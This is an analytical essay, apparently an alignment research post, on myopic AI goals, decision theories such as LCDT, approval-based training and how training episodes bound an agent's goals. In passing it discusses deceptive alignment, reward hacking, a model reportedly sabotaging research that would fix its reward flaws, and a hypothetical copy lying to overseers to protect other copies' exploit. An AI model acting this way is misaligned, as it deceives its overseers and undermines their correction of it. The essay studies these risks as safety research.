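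His claim is also weaker than the claim that next-action goals are the simplest of all. The later steps of his plan, which involve checking that a model belongs to the class and keeping it there during training, require only that myopia not take too many bits to specify. He says that myopia need not be the most natural thing for a system to learn.

### The price of ignoring other agents

According to Hubinger, a goal defined on actions deals with the simplest problems, such as an agent acquiring more computers so that it can imitate better. Harder problems remain, since the agent might still cooperate with copies of itself, change its own program, or build other agents that do plan ahead. He cites a decision theory called LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") as proof that an agent can avoid all of these.

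Ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects. It uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and some nodes stand for decisions. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds a step in which the agent, before choosing, cuts the last arrow on every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. The agent then fills in those other decisions from fixed probabilities that its choice can't affect. An LCDT agent therefore acts as though it can't influence what other agents decide or what it will decide later.

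For example, in one of the post's test problems, an agent earns points by matching a human's choice in a series of rounds. If it gets every earlier round wrong, the human will copy its choice in the last round, which is worth enough points that a CDT agent fails the earlier rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent removes the causal links between its early choices and the human's last one from its model. Failing has no benefit in that model, so the agent matches the human in all the earlier rounds, where it knows what the human will choose. The human then chooses at random in the last round, and the agent can only guess.

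The same cut makes the agent incompetent at ordinary tasks. It has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes the request won't affect what the person does. If a human gives it points for approved answers, it is indifferent between all answers. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes getting around this by using such agents to simulate other systems, such as HCH. Joe Collman, commenting on Hubinger's post, doubts this would work, because a simulation of HCH contains agents, and an LCDT agent would assume that its changes elsewhere in the simulation couldn't affect how those agents behave.

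LCDT also doesn't remove long-term planning altogether. An LCDT agent can't cause its later self to finish a paperclip factory, but it may still start building one if it expects its later self to carry on and the work can produce paperclips without involving any other agent. If its fixed probabilities instead implied that it would do nothing after today, starting the factory would lose its value. So whether an LCDT agent plans for the long term depends partly on an assumption about its own future behavior that someone has to specify.

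The concept of an agent adds the most to the length of LCDT's description. LCDT works only if the world model marks which things in it make decisions. If the model represented a person as a mass of neurons, none of which counted as an agent, LCDT would allow the AI to deceive that person. Hubinger concedes that specifying what an agent is takes "a bunch of bits", so he doesn't expect the final answer to look much like LCDT. He thinks LCDT shows that specifying myopia is no harder than specifying agency, and he suspects that much simpler versions exist.

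Loosening the cut does not obviously help. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* considers a version that follows an action's effects through one other decision before cutting them off. An agent using that version already fails the early rounds of the matching problem on purpose, where an arrow runs directly from each early choice to the human's last one.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked in the comments why any of this should be more natural than a goal such as "obey humans". Hubinger answered that people already know how to build myopic optimizers, if they don't need to be competitive, whereas nobody knows how to build an optimizer of any ability level that obeys humans. Ngo asked which optimizers he meant, and the thread contains no reply.

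Even with good examples, the answer would prove less than Hubinger needs. A working myopic program puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Lacking a program for obedience doesn't show that the shortest one is long, because a short program may exist that nobody has found. An advanced AI will also have learned a great deal about people and about following instructions, so it might be able to point to obedience with a short description. Building the concept from nothing is the hard part for an engineer, but the conditional measure doesn't count that part because the agent has already learned the concept.

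### How long the name of a goal is

A forum analysis from 2022, written under Hubinger's mentorship, tried to compare such descriptions more carefully. It considered an AI whose task is to imitate human responses. A myopic imitator simply outputs what the human would say. Its rivals include deceptively aligned systems, which give the same output because doing well in training serves some other goal. The analysis asked which of them a strong simplicity prior would favour, and rested on six assumptions:

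1. The trained network closely approximates a program, in a language that allows functions to be reused and to call themselves.
2. The network contains an interpreter that can run short algorithms written in its own internal symbols.
3. Training picks at random among all programs that fit the data perfectly and stay below certain limits of length and running time, with shorter programs more likely.
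4. Early training on a large body of data builds a world model, whose functions remain available free of charge.
5. Later training on the specific task adds a short algorithm that controls the output, and only this algorithm's length matters to the comparison.
6. The limits on computation are generous enough for every candidate but rule out something as demanding as AIXI.

With these assumptions, the cost of a goal depends on the length of the names it uses. An efficient code gives short names to things a program refers to often, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. If x is a function or concept, its name takes about

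−log2(uses of x / uses of all names) bits.

A concept that accounts for one in every 1,000 references in the network's internal program has a name about 10 bits long, and one that accounts for one in a million has a name about 20 bits long. Each time the frequency halves, the name gets one bit longer. Better codes also use context. For example, a number is likely after a plus sign, so it takes fewer bits there than elsewhere.

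These name lengths favour the plain imitator. Any AI that has learned a lot about the world must already have some way of predicting what a person will say. The imitator needs only to call that function with the right person and context and output the result. If the prediction is imperfect, the analysis also counts the information needed to memorise every case where it differs from the training data. It counts this list of exceptions uncompressed, because a clever enough compression scheme could itself be one of the dangerous algorithms.

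The analysis also defines myopia so that a myopic AI can contain a model of a far-sighted human. An AI may have many parts that generate options and choose among them. It counts as myopic if no part that can determine its final output chooses by long-term consequences. A part that simulates a person's choices is exempt, provided that its options are only the person's and can't become the AI's own output. The author notes that this doesn't work if a network fails to separate information about the person's options from information about its own.

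Myopic imitators usually did best. Of the two leading ones, the plain human imitator seemed to have good properties, though it sometimes did worse than a rival because only the rival could exploit a flaw in the training signal. The other predicted what the training data would contain, and in some cases it behaved terribly outside training.

The result supports the myopic side less than it first seems to. Copying a person's next response is already close to a next-action goal, and the world model supplies nearly everything needed to do it. An imitator has no such advantage on a task such as running a business for ten years. The comparison is also between different goals, whereas the stamp example compares the same goal with and without a time limit.

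The author is quite confident that the six assumptions do not apply to current deep learning systems, which seem to rely more on specialised circuits and on interpolating between examples than on compact programs. The author presents the method as the main contribution and asks readers to treat the specific results cautiously.

Under this method, an algorithm made of four names at 15 bits each takes 60 bits to write out. If people discuss the algorithm online under a single name, an AI may learn that name. A name that distinguishes it from a trillion other things takes only about 40 bits, and an instruction to run the named algorithm may add only a few more. Saving 20 bits makes an algorithm about a million times as likely under the prior, so a blog post describing a deceptive algorithm could make an AI more likely to adopt it. The author therefore moved the detailed comparisons to a separate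 document and scrambled the link to keep web crawlers out.

### Where the foresight goes

Critics of Hubinger's plan accept that an agent could have a next-action goal, but doubt that it could be useful without far-sighted reasoning somewhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked how a myopic system would design a nanosystem, a machine built at the scale of molecules. The machine would have to serve its purpose over hours or days, so the design must take that time into account. He argued that it doesn't matter whether any single component looks ahead, just as it doesn't matter that a computer's individual transistors don't model the future.

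Another commenter, TekhneMakre, read this as a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reading. On this reading, if a system's plans reliably bring about particular distant results, something must have reasoned about distant results. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, later gave a simple example. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, someone who wants to be sure of getting there needs a plan that changes depending on which road is closed. A plan to change the world must cope with far more obstacles, possibly including the AI's own designers trying to switch it off.

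John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, split the objection into two claims, that the most important tasks require long-term thinking and that a myopic solver can't do them. Hubinger accepts the first but rejects the second, because a myopic solver can copy HCH. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that this moves the long-term thinking into HCH, which then becomes either dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

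A commenter called dxu, speaking partly for Yudkowsky, put the resulting dilemma to Hubinger. If an AI learns to imitate a far-sighted process X well, it also copies whatever would lead X to deceive people. If it imitates X too poorly to reproduce the deception, it has probably also lost the planning ability that made X worth copying, because deception is one of the strategies that general planning produces.

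Hubinger replied that X should be something that wouldn't deceive anyone. He agreed that imitating a deceiver produces deception, and that any competitive myopic agent must fully understand long-term reasoning. His proposal adds speed, since HCH is too slow to run, and a guarantee that the imitator has no separate aim. An agent that really wants only to match X's next action has no reason to give a bad answer today to gain something next year. He also conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough for the hardest tasks. One of his stronger alternatives is to output the hypothesis with the highest score when HCH's prior probability for it is multiplied by how well it fits the evidence.

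That alternative takes longer to describe than "imitate HCH", so the disagreement matters for description length. An agent with a long-term goal also needs foresight, so this need doesn't put the next-action agent at a disadvantage. The length of its goal depends on what the goal must refer to. "What this person would say" may take little description if the world model already includes the person. HCH is an imaginary process, so the goal has to build it from simpler parts, and each refinement that makes it more capable adds description.

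TekhneMakre also questioned in what sense a next-action goal is "natural" if people have to work to get an agent that has one. He argued that a system able to reason about distant consequences will by default develop goals about them, and that what happens by default has some claim to be called natural. Hubinger agreed that this is the default but denied that it is necessary. Ngo similarly argued that an AI learning to imitate HCH has to plan for the long term anyway, so it might more naturally pick up HCH's long-term goals than the idea of imitation. Hubinger accepted that simply training an AI to imitate HCH would probably produce some other goal, and relied on later steps of his plan to address this. A short description would therefore not be enough to make a next-action goal likely.

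### A score with a forecast inside

Imitation is one way to fill in M. Another is approval, where a supervisor scores each action as the agent takes it. Ngo has argued against expecting much safety from approval, because the score can incorporate a complete forecast of the action's long-term effects.

The mathematics is short. In reinforcement learning, the optimal Q-function gives the value of taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible for ever after. An agent that maximises this value at each step, without looking any further, does exactly what the best long-term planner would do. The reverse holds as well. For any approval score M, there is a reward for which M is the optimal Q-function. If action a leads from s to a new situation s′, that reward is

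R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. With γ = 1 and no penalty outstanding, the long-run value of pressing is −9 and that of refraining is 0. If a supervisor uses these values as approval scores, an agent that cares only about its next score will refrain, just as a far-sighted agent would. After pressing, the agent does best to refrain from then on, for a remaining total of −10. The formula therefore gives pressing a reward of −9 − (−10) = 1, as in the original problem.

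The full description of "maximise the score of the next action" includes M, the measure used to score the action. If M is "how many stamps this action will eventually lead to", the description contains the whole long-term goal, so it can't be much shorter than that goal. Next-action goals are short only when their scores are short to describe, as with honesty or the approval of a person the agent already knows how to predict. If a supervisor does the forecasting and the agent only wants approval, the agent's goal still has to refer to the supervisor's judgment, and its world model has to predict that judgment.

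Ngo doubts that approval avoids manipulation either. He imagines an AI writing a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor must predict where the story is going. If the AI plans to work propaganda for AI into the book, a supervisor who predicts the plot in enough detail may be swayed by the propaganda and approve the opening. With a less detailed prediction, the supervisor can't judge whether the book will sell. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts the example to show that hiding information from the supervisor makes manipulation harder but makes the scores less useful. A supervisor who rejects whatever is unclear will limit the agent to actions with obvious and immediate benefits.

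The argument for scoring actions by a person's approval depends on the kinds of mistakes people make. In one experiment, an AI trained to win a boat race on points went round in circles collecting them and never finished. Someone judging each steering move would have disapproved long before the end. A careless reward for results can give an extreme strategy a high score, but a person scoring actions is unlikely to approve every step of such a strategy by accident. This may make approval safer, but it doesn't make the person's scores any simpler to specify.

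In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a method built on this division of labour, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains an AI to choose each action based on whether a human thinks the action is good overall. For example, a coding assistant might first write tests and then write a program to pass them. If training rewards only the final result, the assistant may learn to write tests so easy that any program passes. Under MONA, the tests have to look worthwhile to the supervisor when the assistant writes them, and the assistant gets no credit for making its later work easier. The method still requires a long-term forecast, but the supervisor makes it instead of the AI.

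### The button and the agent's copies

The approval scores made an agent with γ = 0 refrain from pressing by changing what it maximised. Such an agent may also refrain when it maximises only its own reward in the present episode. In any episode after the first, that reward has two parts, +1 if the agent presses now and −10 if its predecessor pressed last time. The predecessor has already chosen, so a causal reasoner treats the second part as fixed and presses for the extra point.

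But the predecessor was running the same program in the same situation, so whether the agent presses or refrains, it can be fairly sure that its predecessor did the same. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason the same way will make the same choice. When the match is perfect, an agent that presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 in the present episode, and one that refrains gets 0. The agent therefore does 9 points better by refraining, even though it counts only the present episode's reward.

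The match need not be perfect. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed if the agent presses, and q the probability that it pressed if the agent refrains. Pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p and refraining has −10q, so an agent that treats its own choice as evidence refrains whenever

p − q > 0.1.

As the first section showed, an ordinary agent that discounts the future refrains when γ is above 0.1. So in this problem, a modest correlation with its past self leads an agent to refrain, just as a modest concern for its future self does. For a causal reasoner, p and q are equal because pressing now can't change what has already happened, so the threshold is never reached.

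The same threshold can also arise when an agent does not know what time it is. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button so that pressing it takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000 instead of from the next one. An agent that puts more than 10 per cent probability on being past step 1,000 expects to lose more than the one point it gains, so it doesn't press. It cares only about its present reward but doesn't know which step it is on. The post applies this to an AI that can't tell whether it is still in training. Such an AI might behave deceptively because the expected benefit outweighs the loss.

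In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues had an agent play each round of a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperating in this version helps only the agent's future self, so with γ = 0 we would expect the agent to defect every time. Some learning algorithms did consistently defect, but others ended up cooperating. Setting γ = 0 in the training objective therefore doesn't determine what the resulting agent does. The cooperating agents may not have reasoned about copies of themselves, since a learning algorithm can favour cooperation without such reasoning.

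*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests preventing this kind of cooperation with a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would always defect against its copies and break any bargain it seemed to have made with them. It would always think it knew who it was, would never give anything up for benefits that went only to past versions of itself, and would never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Ordinary causal decision theory meets several of these conditions but not the last, because a causal agent can foresee that agents who cooperate with their copies will earn more, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself as one of them. Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so a description of an agent that reliably presses the button would have to include whatever does.

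## What "this episode" or "until tonight" requires an agent to represent

A goal that extends past the next action but doesn't last forever requires both a clock and a boundary, whereas a goal about only the next action needs no clock and one about all time needs no boundary. For example, a stamp-collecting agent that works until tonight must have some idea of what "tonight" means and some way of telling whether it has come. The table compares four limits of this kind.

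| Limit | What the agent must track | How it can differ from what the designer meant |
|---|---|---|
| A date ("until 11:59 pm today") | The current date and time | The clock is wrong, or the agent is off when the deadline passes |
| A duration ("for the next ten minutes") | A starting time and the time elapsed since | The agent misjudges how much time has passed, or starts the ten minutes again |
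| A count ("for the next 100 clicks") | A running total and a rule for what counts | The same count takes seconds in one setting and weeks in another |
| An episode ("until this episode ends") | What an episode is and what ends it | The agent's idea of an episode differs from the stretch that training covers |

### Dates, durations and counts

A language model trained on large amounts of text knows a lot about calendars, so it can easily represent a date. But it learns the current date and time only if the software around it puts a timestamp in its input.

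Training also limits which end dates a goal could have. If 3 March falls within the collector's 100 days of training, the goal "stamps until midnight on 3 March" gives it no reason to collect anything from 4 March onwards. To do well every day with a short-term goal, it needs one about "today", which means a different date each morning. A fixed date long after training ends causes no such problem, so a collector that stops in 2100 would earn the same reward in training as one that never stops.

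The two readings differ even more when the agent is interrupted. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AIs might understand their own identity, points out that developers can pause an AI for any length of time or return it to an earlier state. Suppose they pause the collector at 6 pm and restart it the next morning. It has nothing left to do if its goal refers to the original midnight, but it has another full day if its goal refers to "today".

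A duration requires the agent to remember when it started and to know how much time has passed since, which language models are bad at judging. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, explains that a model has no access to its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to write on a powerful processor and 20 on a consumer one. When asked to predict how long various tasks would take them, GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of about six and GPT-4o by a factor of about four. Asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that tasks lasting 8 seconds had taken 42. On longer tasks using software tools, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. With errors like these and no clock, an agent told to work for ten minutes might stop after two or continue for more than three hours.

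Timestamps help language models less than one might expect. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, gave 18 models conversations in which some time had passed since the model last looked something up, such as a share price. The model had to decide whether to look it up again. Without timestamps, the best model agreed with human judgments just over 55 per cent of the time, on a scale where guessing scores 50. With timestamps, none scored above 65. The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests they were judging time by the number of turns. Further training on similar examples greatly improved the smaller models the researchers retrained.

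The number of turns or tokens is a poor measure of elapsed time because people don't write at a steady rate. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that a user may think for an hour and type one line, or paste in a long document in a second. They gave models exact token counts for two replies, along with timestamps that contradicted the replies' lengths, and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The two smallest models were right only 13 and 16 per cent of the time because they mostly relied on length. Two models trained to reason at length were right 94 and 99 per cent of the time. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds elapsed time to the model as a number separate from the text.

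If only the count matters, the agent doesn't need to know the time, but someone must decide what to count. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the instructions say that tokens in the agent's reasoning and code count towards its limit, but those in the task description and in replies from the software it uses do not. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) keeps separate totals for tokens and tool uses, and counts only successful tool uses. An agent could get round a limit by passing work to a helper whose steps nobody counts.

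The agent doesn't have to keep the total itself. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a small program shows the agent before each round how many times it has used each tool and how many uses remain. But to plan around the limit, the agent must also forecast how much of its budget it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking five models, partway through tasks in four environments, how much more budget they would need to finish. In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. An agent can therefore misjudge how much it can do in its remaining steps even when it knows exactly how many it has.

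### Two meanings of "episode"

For an AI in training, the "episode" in "until this episode ends" can mean two things. Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for whatever unit the developers find natural and give a reward at the end of, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. Its length depends on the gradients, the calculations that determine how each training update changes the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends, and it may be much shorter.

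The period that training pushes an agent to optimize over can differ from what the developers call an episode, without the developers noticing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode, so they might expect the agent to take the point. But the choice is much like the prisoner's dilemma in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, where some agents trained by Q-learning cooperated with their future selves about 90 per cent of the time, despite a discount factor (γ) of 0.

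Carlsmith thinks this happens because Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives points away also usually starts the day with 10 points from the day before, and the method credits these to today's generosity, so a day isn't the incentivized episode for this agent. He similarly warns against treating the prediction of one token as a language model's complete task because, as he understands it, training also encourages the model to do work that will help it predict later tokens.

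The definition has borderline cases. Suppose a supervisor predicts on Monday how many coins an action will have brought in by Friday, and rewards the model on Tuesday. The reward depends on that prediction, but Friday's actual coin count can't have influenced it. Carlsmith doesn't count this as extending the episode to Friday, though he notes that such rewards could train a model to look that far ahead. One commenter called the concept confused and suggested that something Carlsmith treats as impossible by definition may only be rare.

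A model can have a goal that stays within an incentivized episode without having the concept of one. Carlsmith's honest model, whose only goal is to answer honestly, doesn't need to represent when the episode ends. A stamp-collecting model does need some boundary, and if it has no concept of gradients, it will have to use something it can observe, such as the end of a conversation or a reset of its environment. It may also be able to move that boundary. If its goal is to collect as many stamps as possible before the user says goodbye, it has a reason to keep the user talking.

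### Model time and calendar time

The incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time, but a model may not measure time that way, especially before it understands that it is in training. Carlsmith suggests that it might instead count steps in a simulation, tokens in a conversation, or the rounds of computation it can use before replying. He calls this "model time", and it can differ from calendar time. Developers may pause training for a week without adding any steps, or run the same simulation at different speeds. A user may reply after a minute or a month without changing the number of tokens.

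For example, a model might learn during training that it has 100 clicks to complete a task. Suppose 100 clicks take ten minutes in training, and training responds only to what happens in that time. If the developers later use the model in an office where a person approves one click a day, the same 100 clicks would take more than three months, far longer than the training episode.

Carlsmith concludes that his uncertainty about how models will measure time makes goals that reach past the episode more likely. Keeping a goal within the episode requires a limit in calendar time, and a model that measures time in other units, or has no clear sense of time, is less likely to have goals with such a limit.

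In the same example, the limit can also be shorter than the episode. On a computer ten times as fast, 100 clicks take one minute, which is nine minutes less than the original episode. A difference between model time and calendar time makes the limit less likely to match the episode, but doesn't by itself show which will be longer.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that one of Anthropic's models consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. As a result, the model sometimes took shortcuts or left work unfinished. Cognition worked around this by giving the model space for a million tokens but letting it use only 200,000. The mistake concerned the model's working space, and doesn't show that its goal had a time limit. But a model whose goal covered only its remaining tokens could make the same mistake and stop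 pursuing the goal too soon.

There are still two reasons to lean towards Carlsmith's conclusion. One is that counting the agent's own steps may not limit how far ahead its goal extends. Suppose a collector wants as many stamps as possible to arrive before its 100th click. If it orders some and stops at click 95, the 100th click never comes, so every stamp that ever arrives counts. Its designer could avoid this by counting only the stamps in the album when the collector makes its last click, but then the collector would ignore any still in the post. A limit on clicks may also restrict only how the agent works, leaving it free to care about what happens afterwards, as with the model that had five minutes to solve a maths problem.

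The other reason is that training corrects limits that are too short more readily than limits that are too long. If the reward depends on how many stamps arrive by Friday, a collector that ignores everything after Wednesday will earn less, and training will select against its goal. A collector that cares about next month loses reward only if it gives up stamps this week to get more later. After training ends, neither error is corrected, so if the model's clock or computer changes, its limit could become shorter or longer and stay that way.

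### Whose reward is "my reward"?

Some AIs may come to want reward itself instead of stamps or coins. Such a goal also depends on what the AI counts as "my" reward. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. A copy that wants to maximise its reward might care only about the reward for its present episode, or about the reward that every copy gets. In the second case, its goal extends beyond its own episode even if it doesn't care about the distant future, because other episodes are running at the same time.

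*The Artificial Self* describes several places where an AI could draw this boundary. The AI could identify with its weights, one conversation, all the copies running at once, a character, a series of successive models, or a larger system that includes its tools and memory. None of these corresponds closely to a human self, and the paper argues that current AIs have no settled view of which one they are.

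Text written by people may make a wider reading the default. Articles usually refer to an AI by its model name, as in "Claude wrote a poem", and rarely specify which conversation or copy produced the work. A model that learns about AIs from such text may learn to think of itself in the same way. *The Artificial Self* mentions a related effect, in which newer AIs sometimes wrongly claim to be ChatGPT.

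Developers may strengthen the effect by training a model to have the same character in every conversation. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If a model identifies with that character before it learns to seek reward, it might take "my reward" to include reward from every conversation in which the character appears.

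Alex Meinke, commenting on a post about AI goals, also argues that pretraining could favour goals that refer to something in the wider world over those that refer only to the present run. He cites a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and then sabotaged research into preventing this. He interprets the sabotage as an attempt to make reward easier for future copies to get, and calls it mild evidence. He adds that ordinary tasks could also favour such goals when an agent hands work to copies of itself or must continue from a summary after running out of space.

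The narrower reading may still be only a small change away. A model that wants reward for all its copies and one that wants reward only for the present episode have the same target, and both need to understand how the grading works. Changing what the model counts as itself could turn one into the other with little else altered, whereas turning a model that wants paperclips into one that wants reward would require a new target. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. If a few words in a prompt can do that, training can probably also widen or narrow what a model counts as itself.

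The two goals could have the same description, "maximise my reward", with "my" referring to different things in the world model. The narrower reading also needs a definition of "this instance", so it isn't necessarily simpler. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses an account in which switching to a different model partway through a conversation ends the instance, even though the user sees the conversation continue.

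A model's goal can therefore cover only the near future and still include other episodes. For example, a model might want as much reward as possible for all its copies before midnight. Suppose one copy cheats on a coding task by exploiting a flaw in it, and a second copy, in another episode, earns reward for reporting honestly whether the first one cheated. If an honest report would lead the developers to fix the flaw this afternoon, many other copies would lose the chance to exploit it before midnight, so the second copy would have a reason to lie even if lying reduced its own reward.

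Training may then make the model care less about other copies. If the change takes effect tomorrow, the model has no reason to resist it, like the stamp collector that stops caring at midnight. But a model that cares only about its own episode could still want that episode to last for years. Calling a model "myopic" doesn't specify which of these limits it has.

### Existing boundaries and new ones

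How much description a time limit adds depends on what the agent's world model already contains. A collector that understands calendars can refer to midnight in a few bits. If software reports how many steps remain, the goal can refer to that number directly. An agent that has to estimate elapsed time without a clock must use part of its network to do so, even if the goal's text stays short.

The incentivized episode is complex to specify if the model hasn't learned about training. The goal would have to define which later events can affect the updates, and this depends on details of the training method that Carlsmith thinks even developers can easily get wrong. Once the model has learned how its training works, its world model may contain a usable concept of the episode that the goal can point to, so the same limit can become much simpler to specify during training. If the goal forms before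 that happens, a more familiar boundary, such as the end of the conversation, would be simpler. That boundary may fit the episode well in training, where conversations last minutes, but a user might come back to the same conversation a year later.

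## Whether an unlimited, undiscounted goal is completely specified

A goal that covers all time needs no clock or boundary, but it needs a way to compare totals that never stop growing. Suppose one plan brings the stamp collector one stamp a day for ever and another brings two. A collector with any deadline, or any discount factor below 1, would choose the second plan. But if the collector's goal is to maximise the total for ever, both plans score the same, because 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … are both infinite, so the goal, taken literally, gives it no reason to prefer either plan.

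Plans that look ordinary can also tie, because even a small chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite. If two plans each have a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a stamp a day forever, they tie even if one of them also brings in a million stamps tomorrow.

The calculation that favoured unlimited goals by 32 to 1 assumed that such a goal consists only of the rule for counting stamps. But the program that describes a goal has to return a score, and one that adds up an endless stream never finishes. With a discount, the program can stop early with a known limit on its error. For example, with γ = 0.9 and at most one stamp a day, everything after day 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total.

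### A collector that can invest

An endless total can also leave an agent with no best plan. For example, a collector might start at a rate of one stamp a day. Each day it either collects at its current rate or collects nothing and raises the rate by 1, perhaps by writing to dealers.

With a horizon of one day, it collects its single stamp, since investing brings in nothing by tonight. With a horizon of ten days, it should do all its investing first, because a higher rate helps only on later days. If it invests for k days and collects for the rest, it ends with

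(10 − k)(1 + k) stamps.

The total is 10 stamps if it never invests, 28 if it invests for three days, 30 for four or five days, and 28 again for six.

Now suppose the collector lives forever and γ = 0.9. If its rate is w, collecting every day from today is worth w/(1−γ), or 10w. Investing today and collecting every day from tomorrow is worth γ(w+1)/(1−γ), or 9(w+1). Investing is better when w is below 9, and the two are equal when w is 9, so the collector stops investing at a rate of 9 or 10. Its discounted total is about 38.7 either way. It stops at 99 or 100 when γ = 0.99, and at 999 or 1,000 when γ = 0.999.

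Without a discount, it never has a good time to stop. A collector that invests for k days and then collects has (n − k)(k + 1) stamps after n days. Investing for one more day changes this by

n − 2k − 2,

which is negative at first but positive for every n above 2k + 2. If k is 9, for instance, a collector that invests for a tenth day falls behind, draws level on day 20 and leads from then on.

The same reasoning applies to more complicated plans. If a plan keeps collecting, turning one collecting day into an investing day loses that day's stamps but adds a stamp to every later collecting day, so the changed plan eventually yields more stamps. If a plan stops collecting, its total is finite, and collecting one stamp every day does better. Every plan therefore has a better one. A collector that always chose to invest for one more day would invest forever and collect nothing.

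### Rules for comparing endless totals

Economists and computer scientists have several rules that can replace the plain sum. One is the long-run average, which divides the total after n days by n and takes the limit as n grows. Under this rule, two stamps a day correctly rank above one. But as Hutter notes, no finite initial stretch affects the average. A collector that burns its stamps for the first thousand years scores the same as one that keeps them. Even an infinite loss can leave the average unchanged. A collector that skips work on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on loses infinitely many stamps, but the skipped days become too rare to lower its average.

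Some reward streams have no long-run average. In one of Hutter's examples, the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, so the running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. For the investing collector, the problem is that the average has no upper limit. If it invests for k days and then collects forever, it averages k + 1 stamps a day, so investing longer is always better. If it invests and collects on alternate days, its average grows without limit. The same is true of many other plans, and they all tie at infinity, just as the totals did.

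Replacing the average with a discount doesn't always give the same answer. Hutter compares the long-run average reward with the limit, as the agent ages, of the discounted value of its future rewards, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If both the average and this limit exist, they are equal for any bounded rewards and any discount whose weights never rise and have a finite sum. But either can exist without the other. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on average one half, while their discounted value at γ = 0.9 keeps alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47. If the runs of ones and zeros grow by one step each time, the average is still one half, but the discounted value eventually swings almost all the way between 0 and 1, because the runs become much longer than the stretch of future rewards to which a constant γ gives significant weight.

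If the agent's effective horizon grows at least in proportion to its age, the limit of the discounted value exists whenever the average does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the converse holds. A quadratic discount meets both conditions because its horizon is proportional to age. The theorem compares two ways of valuing a given stream, so it doesn't imply that an agent with a constant γ would choose the same plan as one that maximises its average.

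The overtaking criterion compares running totals. In the version that Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives, a stream x = (x1, x2, …) is better than a stream y = (y1, y2, …) if

lim inf (x1 − y1) + (x2 − y2) + … + (xn − yn) > 0 as n grows.

In words, from some day onwards x must stay ahead of y by at least some fixed margin. Under this rule, an extra stamp on day 1 does count, because the stream that has it stays ahead forever. But suppose Alice gets a stamp on every odd day and Bob on every even day. Alice leads by one after each odd day and they are level after each even day, so the rule doesn't rank either above the other. As HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* points out, an "optimal" plan under overtaking may therefore be unbeaten without beating every other plan. The investing collector doesn't have even an unbeaten plan.

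Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, uses discounted goals to judge plans for an undiscounted one. A plan is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1. Such a plan always has the best possible long-run average, though a plan with the best average may not be Blackwell-optimal. If we compare streams in the same way, Alice beats Bob because each of her stamps arrives a day before his. A stamp today also beats a stamp tomorrow, however close γ is to 1, so the rule still slightly favors earlier rewards, while the undiscounted sum does not.

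The three rules give different answers to simple questions. The last pair of streams in the table comes from Hutter's example of runs that double in length. Alice collects a stamp on day 1, on days 4 to 7, on days 16 to 31 and so on, and Bob collects one on each of the other days. Alice leads 5 stamps to 2 after day 7, Bob leads 10 to 5 after day 15, and Alice leads 21 to 10 after day 31. With discounting, the leader also keeps changing as γ approaches 1, though the margins are tiny.

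| Comparison | Long-run average | Overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stamps a day, or one | Two is better | Two is better | Two is better |
| An extra stamp on day 1, or none | Tie | Extra stamp is better | Extra stamp is better |
| Stamps on odd days, or on even days | Tie | Unranked | Odd days are better |
| Alternating runs that double in length | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
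| Plans for the investing collector | Many tie at infinity | No best plan | No best plan |

### How close to 1 is close enough

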